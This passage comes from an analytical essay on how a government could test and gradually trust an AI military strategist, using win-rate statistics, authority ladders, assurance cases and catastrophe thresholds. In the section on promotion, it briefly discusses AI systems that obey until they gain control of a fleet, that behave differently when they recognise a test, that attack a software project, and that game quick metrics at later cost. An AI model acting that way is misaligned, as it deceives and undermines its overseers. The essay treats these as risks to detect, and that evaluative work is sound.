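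tests of the new version. With a 60% win rate and a typical difference of 10 percentage points, 47 old tests count as 16 new ones. Even an unlimited number of old tests would count as only 24, because they can't reveal how the new version differs. If versions typically differ by 5 points, the 47 tests count as 32.

Evaluators can estimate *s* by running several past versions through the same large set of computer wargames. They should use scenarios the developer has never seen, since later versions may have trained on older ones.

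Evaluators can also compare the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Suppose both play 200 scenarios and get the same result in 170. In the other 30, only one version wins, the new one in 18 and the old one in 12. The new version's win rate is 3 points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the new version is unlikely to be much worse than the old one in scenarios of this kind. If each version had played different scenarios, the margin would be nearly 10 points.

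When a model is updated, evidence that it was safe should carry over less readily than evidence that it was dangerous. An update can introduce a rare failure that 200 scenarios would miss, so evaluators should mostly restart their count of scenarios without a disaster. A known flaw may survive retraining, as one did in the Go program KataGo, so evaluators should assume that the new version still has it until attackers have tried hard to exploit it and failed.

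### Discounting old tests

For gradual change, evaluators can give each test a weight that halves after a fixed time, called the *half-life*. Suppose the half-life is six months and the strategist has one major test every two months. The newest test counts as 1, the one before it as 0.79, the next as 0.63 and the next as 0.5. However long testing continues, the total weight cannot exceed

1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.5 + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/3)) ≈ 4.8 tests

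After a year the total is already 3.9, and all the later years together add less than one test.

Discounting older tests also changes the win rate. Four wins followed by two losses give a win rate of 67% if all six tests count equally, but 51% with these weights.

The table shows the largest total weight that a record can reach.

| Half-life | One test every two months | One test every week |
|---|---|---|
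| Six weeks | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Six months | 4.8 | 38 |
| Two years | 18 | 151 |

If a test result loses half its weight every six months, even weekly tests never add up to the equivalent of the 47 fresh results needed to tell a 70% win rate from a 50% one. The strategist would need a major test every five or six days. Frequent small tests, such as computer wargames and scored forecasts, are therefore the only practical way to keep a record current in a fast-changing war.

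### Estimating the half-life

The best half-life depends on how quickly the strategist's true win rate changes. If the rate is near 60% and typically drifts up or down by about 11 points in two months, the best half-life is about six months. If it drifts half as much, the best half-life is about a year.

To measure the drift, evaluators can freeze one version of the AI and run it through 1,000 computer wargames every two months, each time against opponents using the enemy's latest weapons and tactics. Suppose it wins 64% of the first set, then 52%, 58% and 45%. The changes are −12, +6 and −13 points. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a typical change of 11 points, which suggests a half-life of six months. Luck alone would typically change the win rate by only about 2 points.

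Three changes are too few for a reliable estimate, and simulated opponents may adapt more slowly than real ones. Estimates can differ widely even for a documented decline. Excalibur's hit rate halved about every two months if it fell steadily from 55% to 6% in seven months, but every 12 days if it fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks, as Patt said. An evaluator should probably calculate the strategist's record with several half-lives and see whether the conclusion changes.

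### When to restart the count

Sometimes the change is too sudden for a half-life to handle. Morse and Kimball warned against combining data from before and after a change in enemy tactics. They also recommended a monthly chart of a measure such as the sweep rate, which can reveal a new enemy countermeasure. For an AI strategist, the warning signs would include:

- forecasts that start to miss in the same direction, such as bridges that keep standing when the AI expected them to fall
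- plans that fail for the same reason in unrelated tests
- news that the enemy has captured important equipment, game records or a copy of the AI

If the AI starts doing worse, the human staff's results help identify the cause. If the staff are also doing worse, the war has probably changed. If only the AI is, the enemy may have learned to counter it, or an update may have damaged it.

Wins and losses alone are a slow way to detect that a strategist has become worse. A strategist that wins 70% of its tests has only a 3% chance of losing at least four out of five, so losing that many would be a reasonable alarm. But if its win rate had dropped to 40%, the next five tests would set off the alarm only about a third of the time.

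Evaluators should decide in advance which events will restart the AI's track record. Good reasons would be an untested new model, the theft of a copy of the AI, or the failure of a weapon that most of its winning plans relied on. The vendor should not make the decision, because it would be tempted to restart the record after every run of losses. Evaluators should also keep the list of known flaws when they restart.

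Restarting the record is easier if the alternative has stayed in use. Morse and Kimball advised commanders comparing two tactics to use the one that seemed better twice as often as the other, and about ten times as often once the chance that the other was better fell below one in ten. Occasional trials of the weaker tactic would show whether the enemy had changed something. A headquarters could do the same in its wargames by playing one in ten with the human staff's plan.

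### Testing the ability to adapt

If every tactic expires, evaluators may do better to test how well the AI strategist adapts. Patt testified that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50% efficiency, while those that relied on companies to do it struggled to reach 20%. The units with programmers may have been better in other ways too, but a gap that large suggests that adapting quickly matters.

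A wargame whose rules change midway could test this. Suppose the AI has to defend an island over ten moves:

1. An independent team writes dozens of possible changes and seals each in an envelope. In one, enemy jamming cuts the hit rate of the defender's guided missiles from 60% to 10%. In another, a neighbouring country closes its airspace. A third of the envelopes contain no change.
2. The umpire draws an envelope and opens it after a randomly chosen move between the third and the seventh. The players aren't told what it contains and see only the consequences, such as missiles that miss.
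3. After each move, the AI forecasts events such as how many of its next ten missiles will hit.
4. The human staff plays the same games. In some extra games, the umpire makes the AI or the staff keep to its original plan after the change.

The extra games show how much adapting helps. Suppose the AI wins 70% of games with no change, 30% when it has to keep its original plan after a change, and 55% when it can replan. Replanning recovers 25 of the 40 percentage points lost to the change, or 63%. If the staff's figures are 60%, 40% and 54%, replanning recovers 70% of their loss. The AI still wins slightly more often after one change, but that lead could disappear in a war with several.

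The forecasts show whether the AI has noticed what went wrong. The Germans responded energetically to the new British radar, but their special paint was useless because they had misjudged the cause. The empty envelopes test whether the AI makes the Allied mistake of giving up a method that still works.

A record of adapting should stay valid longer than a record of winning with particular tactics, but not for ever. If the developer retrains the AI on these games, it may learn the team's favourite surprises. The team can also only write changes it can imagine, and the officers at Newport never imagined the kamikazes. The team could partly get around this by taking some changes from wars that began after the AI's training ended.

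## Widening an AI's authority step by step

When test results go out of date within months, a headquarters needs a steady supply of new ones. It could get some by having the AI strategist work on decisions where mistakes would do little harm, and giving it more authority as long as it does well, much as armies promote officers.

The ladder below has six rungs. The decision counts are rough guesses for one large command, and the rules are examples of what a government might write down before it starts.

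| Rung | What the AI decides | Decisions a year | Grounds for promotion | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow planning | Nothing, because the staff's plan is the one used | 50 | Blind raters prefer its plans, and its forecasts beat the staff's | Repeated plans that break orders or cannot work |
| Logistics and routing | Which ship or aircraft carries what, and by which route | 20,000 | More cargo on time than the staff manages, at no hidden cost | A month of worse results than the staff's |
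| Single missions | Forces, route and timing for one patrol, rescue or strike | 300 | More successes than the staff on comparable missions | A second serious breach of its limits within 100 missions |
| Limited operations | Several weeks of linked missions, with capped forces in a fixed area | 2 | Results close to what wargames predicted, several times running | Any action outside its limits |
| Theatre campaign | The plan for a war in one region | Under 0.1 | Almost none that would arrive in time | Warning signs agreed before the war |
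| National strategy | Whether to fight, for what, and when to stop | One in a generation | No higher rung | The government's decision, at any time |

Limited operations produce one ten-thousandth as many results as routing. At the top two levels of authority, developers would probably retire a version of the AI before it made any decisions.

### Planning alongside the staff

In *shadow planning*, the AI gets the same orders and intelligence as the human staff and writes its own plan by the same deadline. The commander uses the staff's plan. Neither side sees the other's work until both have finished, so that the staff's plan remains an independent baseline.

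This stage costs little and the AI can't cause a defeat, but its own plans are never carried out against an enemy. Suppose a command plans 50 operations a year, and the AI and the staff choose the same main course of action in 35. Those results count equally for both. In the other 15, only the staff's plan is carried out, so nobody learns how the AI's would have gone. If five of those staff plans fail, that doesn't show the AI's plans were better, because they might have failed worse. Evaluators should test these 15 cases in a wargame.

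Evaluators can also ask the commander, before events unfold, whether he or she would have approved the AI's plan. If the answer is usually no, there is no point in giving the AI more authority until someone finds out why.

### Moving cargo

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo worldwide, came close to the logistics rung in the 2026 war with Iran. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that data scientists seated beside the command's operators built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One tool summarised diplomatic cables about matters such as access to bases and permission to fly over other countries. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the past day's movements, including late ones, which used to take four or five people hours to prepare.

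These tools summarised information and did not choose routes, so they belong just below the logistics rung. The time saved does not measure the summaries' accuracy, which officers could check only by reading a sample of the cables themselves.

If the command did let an AI choose routes, it would get clear evidence sooner than it could at any higher level of authority. Evaluators could assign each shipment to the AI or the staff at random, which is acceptable when both routes are safe. Suppose the staff gets 90% of shipments there on time and the AI gets 92%. With the same error risks as in the campaign calculations, evaluators would need about 3,200 shipments in each group to detect the difference. At 20,000 shipments a year, that would take about four months.

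### AI pilots and the safety switch

The best-documented case of an AI moving from simulation to real equipment is Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It tested flying rather than planning, but its sequence of tests is a good model for single missions.

In 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it took head-on gun shots that pilots' training rules forbid. DARPA then moved from simulation to a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots aboard who could switch the AI off. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to head-on passes within 2,000 feet. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but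 did not disclose who won.

The programme made 21 flights in that period. Even if all 21 had gone without a takeover, the true rate of takeovers could be as high as 13%. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time, so the flights tested a series of related systems rather than one.

A safety pilot can take control in a second or two, but a commander who sees on day 12 that a campaign is failing has already landed the army. The commander has to rely on early warning signs and the staff's reserve plan, which are a much weaker safeguard than a safety pilot.

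Evidence also accumulates more slowly from missions than from shipments. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from 85% takes about 680 missions planned by the AI and another 680 planned by the staff, which is four and a half years at a combined 300 a year. The staff should pick missions that either it or the AI could plan, then draw lots to decide who plans each one, so that nobody gives the AI the easy ones.

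Demotion can be quicker. Under the rule in the table, an AI that seriously breaches its limits in 0.5% of missions has a 9% chance of losing its authority within 100 missions, while one that does so in 3% of missions has an 80% chance. If a good system is wrongly demoted, humans only have to take over the planning for a few months, so a strict rule makes sense.

### Who signs

The Pentagon already has a formal approval process for some AI weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), certain weapons need a senior review on top of the usual one. Three top officials must approve a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The deputy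 secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, so these rules may have changed. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration.

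It is hard to tell how well the review works. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Four years later, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

An AI strategist would probably fall outside the directive, because it writes plans and does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Even that definition might not cover a campaign planner, which could cause far more deaths than any single weapon. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) looks like a better fit for an AI strategist, because it proposed review and verification requirements for military "artificial intelligence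 capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons.

### Limited operations

A limited operation might be an evacuation, a month of convoy escorts or a raid on a pirate base. Its limits could follow the aims that Senator Ruben Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), attributes to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: that a system works as intended, stays within a geographical area, can be stopped, and withstands an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. The staff would keep its own plan up to date and be ready to take over from the AI.

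Limited operations are nearly useless as a record of wins. At two a year, it would take over 23 years to complete the 47 operations needed to tell a 70% win rate from a 50% one. Ten operations without a disaster would take five years and would still be consistent with a disaster rate of up to 26%.

Real operations are valuable mainly as a check on wargames and simulations. Before each operation, evaluators should write down what the wargames and simulations predict, such as when the port will open and how many ships the enemy will damage. If the simulator predicts two damaged ships and the enemy damages nine, commanders have reason to doubt the AI's simulated victories, even if there are ten thousand of them. If several operations of different kinds go roughly as predicted, the simulated record deserves more weight.

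The limits also narrow what commanders can learn. An AI with only four ships and no permission to strike the mainland can't show how it would fight with forty ships and permission to strike. A strong enemy may also hold back its best weapons in a small clash and study the AI.

### How human commanders earn authority

American officers command a few dozen soldiers, then a few hundred, then several thousand, over more than 20 years. A 1986 law, described by Task & Purpose, also requires them to serve at least 22 months in a post involving more than one service before becoming a one-star general or admiral. Most have never planned a large war, so armies look for tests that might show who could plan one.

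The US Army held the largest such test in 1941, when hundreds of thousands of troops fought mock campaigns in Louisiana and the Carolinas. *The U.S. Army GHQ Maneuvers of 1941* (Gabel, 1991) recounts them in detail. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, saw them as a "combat college for troop leading". Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II* reports that the Army afterwards relieved 31 of the 42 corps and division commanders or moved them to career-ending jobs. It promoted Eisenhower, then a staff officer, and put Omar Bradley in line for rapid promotion.

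The Army's eventual victory and the fame of several officers it favoured don't show that the manoeuvres predicted performance in war, because most of the generals who lost their commands never led troops in battle. At most 11 of the 42 could have had a wartime record to compare with their performance in 1941. With 11 people, only a correlation of about 0.76 or more would be likely to stand out from chance, and few tests predict job performance that well.

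Marshall had other information, including from years of personal acquaintance. Rawson (2011) emphasises efficiency ratings and networking in the choice of commanders for the divisions bound for Normandy. HistoryNet argues that the manoeuvres were mainly a test of training, organisation and technique. Defense Media Network lists James Van Fleet among the rising stars of 1941, but according to HistoryNet he was still a colonel on D-Day because Marshall had confused him with a similarly named officer on his blacklist. Van Fleet commanded a corps by the end of the war.

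The manoeuvres led to at least one false conclusion about technique. Their director, General Lesley McNair, favoured anti-tank units and took the results as proof that these would beat tanks, but combat showed otherwise. Generals who used tanks well may therefore have received lower ratings in the manoeuvres than they deserved.

The Pentagon announced a new test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, on 22 September 2026. *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that colonels and Navy captains seeking their first star will have to solve a military problem and make decisions under pressure. A memo in May had named the skills as operational analysis, communication and decision-making. The services are developing their own versions. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a summary of press coverage,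 lists written exams, digital wargames, simulations and AI-enabled evaluations among the formats. If the services use different formats, a high score in one may mean little in another.

Lieutenant General Thomas Savage, who runs Marine Corps training, called the evaluation "an objective data point" that complements what the service already knows about an officer (Terrill, 2026, *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals*). Objective scoring removes some favouritism, but the evaluation is too new for anyone to know whether its scores predict success in war. The Pentagon could begin to find out by hiding the first few years of scores from promotion boards and comparing them with how the officers later do in large exercises. If boards use the scores immediately, the low scorers will drop out of the comparison, as they did in 1941.

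AI systems can already pass one test for senior officers. The U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* describes a pilot in which faculty panels gave four commercial models the college's final oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them. A colonel takes the examination after a long career, so examiners can assume that one who talks well about strategy has also led tired people and seen supplies fail to arrive, but they can't assume this of a language model that gives the same answers.

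### Why a good record below may not hold above

Success at a low level of authority supports promotion only if the next level requires the same abilities and motives. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of preserving whatever made the AI trustworthy at the level below. After five steps, the chance that it remains is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. New evidence at each level can restore confidence, but there is very little of it at the higher levels.

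Some failures can't show up in lower-level work. A routing mistake delays or occasionally loses a shipment, but it can't start a nuclear war, so a million good routes don't test whether the AI would start one. The 3/*n* rule for disasters applies only to trials in which the disaster could have happened.

Results also take longer to appear as an AI moves up to higher-level decisions. Evaluators know within days whether cargo arrived, but an AI can do well on such quick measures by making later results worse. It might get 98% of flights away on time by postponing maintenance, and leave half the aircraft grounded six months later. Evaluators can catch this in a logistics trial by counting the spare parts and overdue inspections at the end. If a campaign planner uses up the nation's missiles in the first month, its plan may look very successful until the second year.

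In the early steps, someone else sets the aim. An AI that routes cargo doesn't have to decide whether the cargo should go, but a strategist has to decide what is worth fighting for and when the losses have become too great. A human commander's record can also leave that judgment untested. Douglas MacArthur had held nearly every level of command when his landing at Inchon turned the Korean War around in September 1950. Within weeks he was sending his armies towards the Chinese border and discounting signs that China would intervene. China did intervene, and in April 1951 President Truman dismissed MacArthur after he had publicly opposed keeping the war limited. Inchon was excellent evidence that MacArthur could plan a landing, but it gave Truman little basis for predicting how the general would behave when his government wanted to avoid a bigger war.

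Motives are harder to check than abilities. An AI that cared about something other than its orders would have little to gain by disobeying while it routed cargo, and might obey until it controlled a fleet. An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident in October 2026 in which a model had attacked a real software project, newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

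Real work at lower levels of authority helps with this because it isn't a test, and evaluators can mix in drills that look the same. But they can't hide an increase in authority from the AI. If it commands forty ships, it will be able to tell from the reports it receives.

### Officers who stop checking

The more good plans officers approve, the less carefully they will read the next one. Suppose 4% of an AI's plans contain a serious error at first, and officers catch 90% of these. Commanders then execute a seriously flawed plan 0.4% of the time. A year later, only 2% of the plans contain a serious error, but the officers have relaxed and catch only 30% of them. Commanders now execute a seriously flawed plan 1.4% of the time (2% × 70%), more than three times as often as before, even though the AI has improved.

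Speed makes this worse. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software that could easily produce options faster than anyone can check them. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making Air Force leaders comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. But making leaders comfortable is a risky goal unless their comfort rises and falls with the AI's results.

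A headquarters can test how well its officers catch errors by inserting faulty plans among those they review, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If officers miss too many, the headquarters should reduce the AI's authority, even though the AI has done nothing wrong. Staff should also log every error they correct in the AI's plans. Otherwise the AI will get credit for plans that succeeded only because people fixed them, and on that basis could be given more authority in situations where nobody has time to make corrections.

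Staffs that no longer plan will also forget how. At any stage where the AI is in charge, the human staff could do shadow planning for a tenth of the cases, which would preserve both the human baseline for comparison and the ability to fall back on human planners.

### Skipping rungs

Both crises and peacetime competition create pressure to widen an AI's authority early. The June memorandum tells agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in war, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revised directive compressed testing and validation. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for a command that the defense secretary had proposed only two months earlier.

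A government should set conditions for emergency promotions in peacetime rather than ban them, because it would probably ignore a ban if it were losing a war. A named official would have to sign, the AI could rise only one step, and the authority would end after 30 days unless the official renewed it. The law on waivers already requires a written reason and an expected duration. Results from the emergency should count towards the AI's record only if evaluators collected them as carefully as in peacetime.

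People who favor moving faster reply that a less scrupulous rival may widen its AI's authority sooner and win. They have a point, especially about lower levels of authority such as supply routing, where an army that routes its supplies worse for five years gains nothing from caution. But a careful evaluation of routing takes months, so going step by step causes little delay there.

The argument for early promotion is weaker for whole campaigns. Suppose a sound AI would raise the chance of winning by 10 points, and one with a hidden flaw would lower it by 30. Early promotion then improves the overall chance of winning only if the chance of a hidden flaw is below 25%. A rival's haste may give a government less time to estimate that chance, but it doesn't make the government's own AI any sounder. If the rival's AI is flawed, a government that promotes its own AI just as early would add a second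 risk of disaster to the same war.

A government can save time without skipping steps by collecting evidence for several at once. While the AI routes cargo, it can also shadow-plan missions and campaigns, play wargames and make forecasts. When the AI earns one increase in authority, the government will already have part of the evidence for the next.

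## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

To decide whether to execute an AI strategist's opaque plan, a government would have to weigh together several kinds of results, such as win rates from wargames, Brier scores, raters' marks and the outcomes of a few small operations. Engineers who must show that a reactor or an aircraft is safe face a similar problem, and many of them set out their reasoning in an *assurance case*.

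### Setting out the argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) mainly concerns cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them. For example, an AI's record of winning 80% of its wargames might be offered as evidence for the claim that its plan would win a particular war. The case also needs an argument for why games against those opponents, under those rules, are a guide to that war.

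An assurance case should also list its *defeaters*, the reasons it might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised each doubt, what it assumes and how much damage it could do. If evaluators dismiss a doubt, they should write down why, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

Here is a short case for an invented AI strategist, version 3, which a navy wants to use to defend the island in the earlier example. The main claim is that, if the enemy tries to land in 2027, the government would do better with version 3's plan than with its staff's. This depends on three narrower claims:

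1. Version 3's plans succeed 75% of the time, and the staff's 60%.
2. Version 3's plans lead to catastrophe rarely enough.
3. The test results would carry over to the real war.

The evaluators list four doubts:

- The simulation and the wargames use the same combat model.
- Version 3 may have recognised that it was in a test.
- No opponent in the wargames was willing to lose its whole fleet.
- The team that tried to defeat version 3 had only a tenth of the computing used to train it.

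*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calculates confidence in the main claim by multiplying together the confidence in each claim it rests on. If evaluators are 90% confident in each of the first two claims and 50% confident that the results would carry over, they should be about 40% confident overall (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). Proving the first two claims beyond doubt would raise that to only 50%, so they should next test whether the results would carry over.

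Several sources can also support the same claim independently. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) points out that such a claim keeps some support even if one source turns out to be worthless.

### Giving each source a weight

Evaluators may want to know whether version 3 succeeds more often than the staff. They can weight each source by how many times more likely its result would be if version 3 succeeds 75% of the time than if it only matches the staff's 60%. They can then multiply the odds that version 3 is better by each weight, as they did with a string of victories. The results and weights here are invented.

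| Source | Result | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real campaigns | None | 1 | There is no evidence either way |
| Simulation | More successes than the staff in 10,000 runs | 3.3 | Luck hardly matters, but the combat model may favour version 3's plans |
| Wargames | More wins than the staff against human teams | 3.3 | Opponents could adapt, but umpires used the same combat model |
| Scored forecasts | Better than the staff on 440 questions | 2 | It can predict the enemy but may still plan badly |
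| Limited operations | Two successes | 1.6 | Each is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 times as likely if version 3 is better |
| Blind ratings | Raters slightly preferred its plans | 1.3 | They could not follow much of the reasoning |
| Historical replays | Sensible plans for ten campaigns | 1.1 | It probably knew how they ended |

The weights multiply to about 50. A commander who was initially 20% confident that version 3 was better (odds of 1 to 4) would end up 93% confident.

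Most of these weights are matters of judgement, so evaluators should agree on them before they see the results. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is also cautious about absolute probabilities, but says comparisons should be useful. Evaluators may not know whether 93% is right but can still work out which doubt matters most.

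### Counting the same error twice

In this case the most important doubt is the combat model, and 93% is too high because both the simulation and the wargames depend on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that makes version 3's plans look good whatever their real merit. If the model is sound, each test favours version 3 90% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it isn't. The weights are then

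- one test: (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 3.3
- both tests: (0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2) ≈ 4.1

Multiplying 3.3 by 3.3 gives 10.8, which counts the possible flaw as two unrelated flaws. With the correct figure of 4.1, the commander's confidence falls from 93% to 82%.

More games with the same model can't raise the joint weight above 5, or the commander's confidence above 85%. But if an independent team showed that the model was sound, the two existing tests would have a joint weight of 81, and confidence would rise to 99%. If the team instead concluded that the model was as likely to be flawed as sound, confidence would fall to 67%. The navy should therefore pay for that check before more games.

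*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that common rules for combining confidence assume independent evidence, an assumption that often fails when several measures use the same data or AI model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that pieces of evidence may be valid under different conditions. For example, a record of forecasting wars in Africa may be weak evidence of how well an AI strategist would forecast a naval war in the Pacific.

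Evaluators should check whether each pair of sources shares a combat model, an intelligence estimate, a referee, damage rules, or opponents who trained at the same school. Before 1941, for example, the US Navy's wargames and exercises shared damage rules.

### Where to set the threshold

How much evidence is enough depends on what the government could gain and lose. Suppose a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a catastrophe −50. The staff's plan succeeds 60% of the time and never ends in catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.6. The AI's plan succeeds 75% of the time when no catastrophe occurs. If its chance of catastrophe is *f*, its expected value is

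0.75(1 − *f*) − 50*f* = 0.75 − 50.75*f*

This is higher than 0.6 only if *f* is below 0.15/50.75, or about 0.3%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that *f* is this low with 95% confidence from trials alone would take about 1,000 trials without a catastrophe. If every war between states supplied one trial, collecting them would take about 2,000 years.

The break-even chance of catastrophe is even lower if version 3 might be no better than the staff. With an 82% chance that its success rate is 75% and an 18% chance that it is 60%, the average is about 72%, and the break-even chance falls to 0.24%.

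A government that cares only about expected value could accept fewer trials, because it needs only its best estimate, rather than the top of a 95% range, to be below 0.3%. If it starts with an estimate of 1%, held as firmly as if it had seen one catastrophe in 100 trials, about 240 more trials without a catastrophe would lower its estimate to 1 in 340, just below the threshold. Requiring 1,000 trials protects against a starting estimate that is too optimistic.

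Both numbers assume that the trials are independent. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or to have a flaw that causes catastrophe in 5% of campaigns. A hundred independent trials without a catastrophe would reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.6%. But if there is a 10% chance that the trials repeat one another, and so count as only one, the chance of a flaw would still be 9%, and more trials would hardly reduce it.

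*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that if assessors give any weight to the possibility that test results are positively correlated, and otherwise assume the worst, more failure-free runs will eventually lower their confidence. This is because a very long run without failures suggests that the tests may all be checking the same thing.

The threshold changes greatly with the stakes:

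| Situation | Value of a catastrophe | The AI's plan is better if its chance of catastrophe is below | Approximate catastrophe-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | −50 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Only a small part of the fleet is at risk | −5 | 2.6% | 110 |
| A catastrophe could mean nuclear war | −1,000 | 0.015% | 20,000 |
| The staff's plan also has a 1% chance of catastrophe | −50 | 1.3% | 230 |
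| The war is being lost | −50 | 20% | 14 |

Much of the difficulty in the basic example comes from assuming that the staff never causes a catastrophe. If the staff's plan has even a 1% chance of causing one, the AI needs less than a quarter as many trials.

A government can also lower the threshold by limiting how much a plan can put at risk. Suppose it forbids version 3 from risking more than a few ships. This reduces the loss in a catastrophe from 50 to 5, but it also cuts the AI's success rate to 70%. About 170 trials would then be enough.

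In the losing war, the staff's plan has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, which here means enemy occupation. If catastrophe is avoided, the staff's plan succeeds 10% of the time and the AI's plan would succeed 30% of the time. Because the staff's plan is already so dangerous, fourteen good trials, perhaps a few months of wargames, could justify switching to the AI.

That conclusion holds only if the AI's worst result is no worse than occupation. If the AI could start a nuclear war, valued at −1,000, the government would have to show that the chance of this was below about 1%, which takes some 290 trials. The government also has to judge correctly how badly the war is going. If the real chance of occupation is 5%, the AI's plan is better only if its own chance of catastrophe is below about 5%. Frightened leaders who believed the chance of occupation was 20% would accept an AI four times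 as dangerous as they should.

### Whether a record can replace an explanation

The calculation treats a well-tested opaque plan as no worse than one that everybody understands. Some medical ethicists defend a similar position on diagnostic software. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a clear theory for removing as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, but clinical trials showed it was wrong. In fields where causes are poorly understood, careful tests can be more reliable than explanations, and rejecting an accurate system because it is opaque can lead to deaths.

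People understand causes poorly in war, but the medical argument for opaque systems holds only when doctors use them for the specific tasks on which testers have proved them. Drug trials can enrol thousands of patients and compare a new treatment with the usual one. An AI that routes cargo could meet that standard within months, but there are too few wars for one that plans theatre campaigns to do so.

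Other ethicists defend explanations because they can expose errors that average accuracy doesn't show. In one well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was right, but only because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors had used it to decide who could go home, asthmatics would have died for lack of that care. Similarly, an AI strategist could learn that a certain port is never attacked and send its fleet elsewhere, when the port had been safe only because the fleet always guarded it. Officers who could follow the AI's reasoning might notice the mistake.

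Some military writers think commanders will have no time for explanations. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will control the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps humans "in the loop" or even "on the loop" will lose. Lacey notes that AI-supported targeting allowed over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Lacey's prediction assumes that AI will be able to do any mental task at least as well as a person.

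Lacey may be right about engagements that last seconds. But a headquarters can prepare a campaign plan months before a war, and an AI that writes one in minutes leaves more time to examine it. Changes to the plan during the war would be harder to check. Speed makes an opaque plan more useful only if the plan is good, because a government that executes a bad plan faster will lose sooner.

The opposing view is that commanders are responsible for what their forces do and can't meet that responsibility by citing an AI's track record. The law of war supports this view because it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who doesn't know why the AI recommends destroying a bridge can't weigh the advantage of doing so, even if the AI has won every wargame.

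*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial compromise. It accepts that no decision-maker can personally reconstruct every part of a complex case, and it allows "warranted deference" on some parts if decision-makers understand what the part contributes and have good grounds to trust the people who produced it. Decision-makers also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify the deference or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

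An opaque plan fits this scheme badly because the commander would be deferring to an understanding that no person has. The test record alone would have to justify the deference. The register would still be useful, because a commander could write in it, "I don't know why the AI expects the reserves to move north on day 12, and the plan fails if they don't." The staff would then know which forecast to test and which event to watch for.

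Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to explain the assurance case in their own words, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence weakened, and defend it without AI assistance. They have devised tests of these abilities but not yet tried them on decision-makers. The tests matter more now that AI can write cases that sound coherent even when no person understands them.

Defenders of AI strategists reply that human generals are opaque too. A general may act on instinct and invent the reasons afterwards, as Clausewitz suspected generals did in their memoirs. Governments still let generals command armies, so defenders argue that demanding a full explanation only from an AI would be a double standard.

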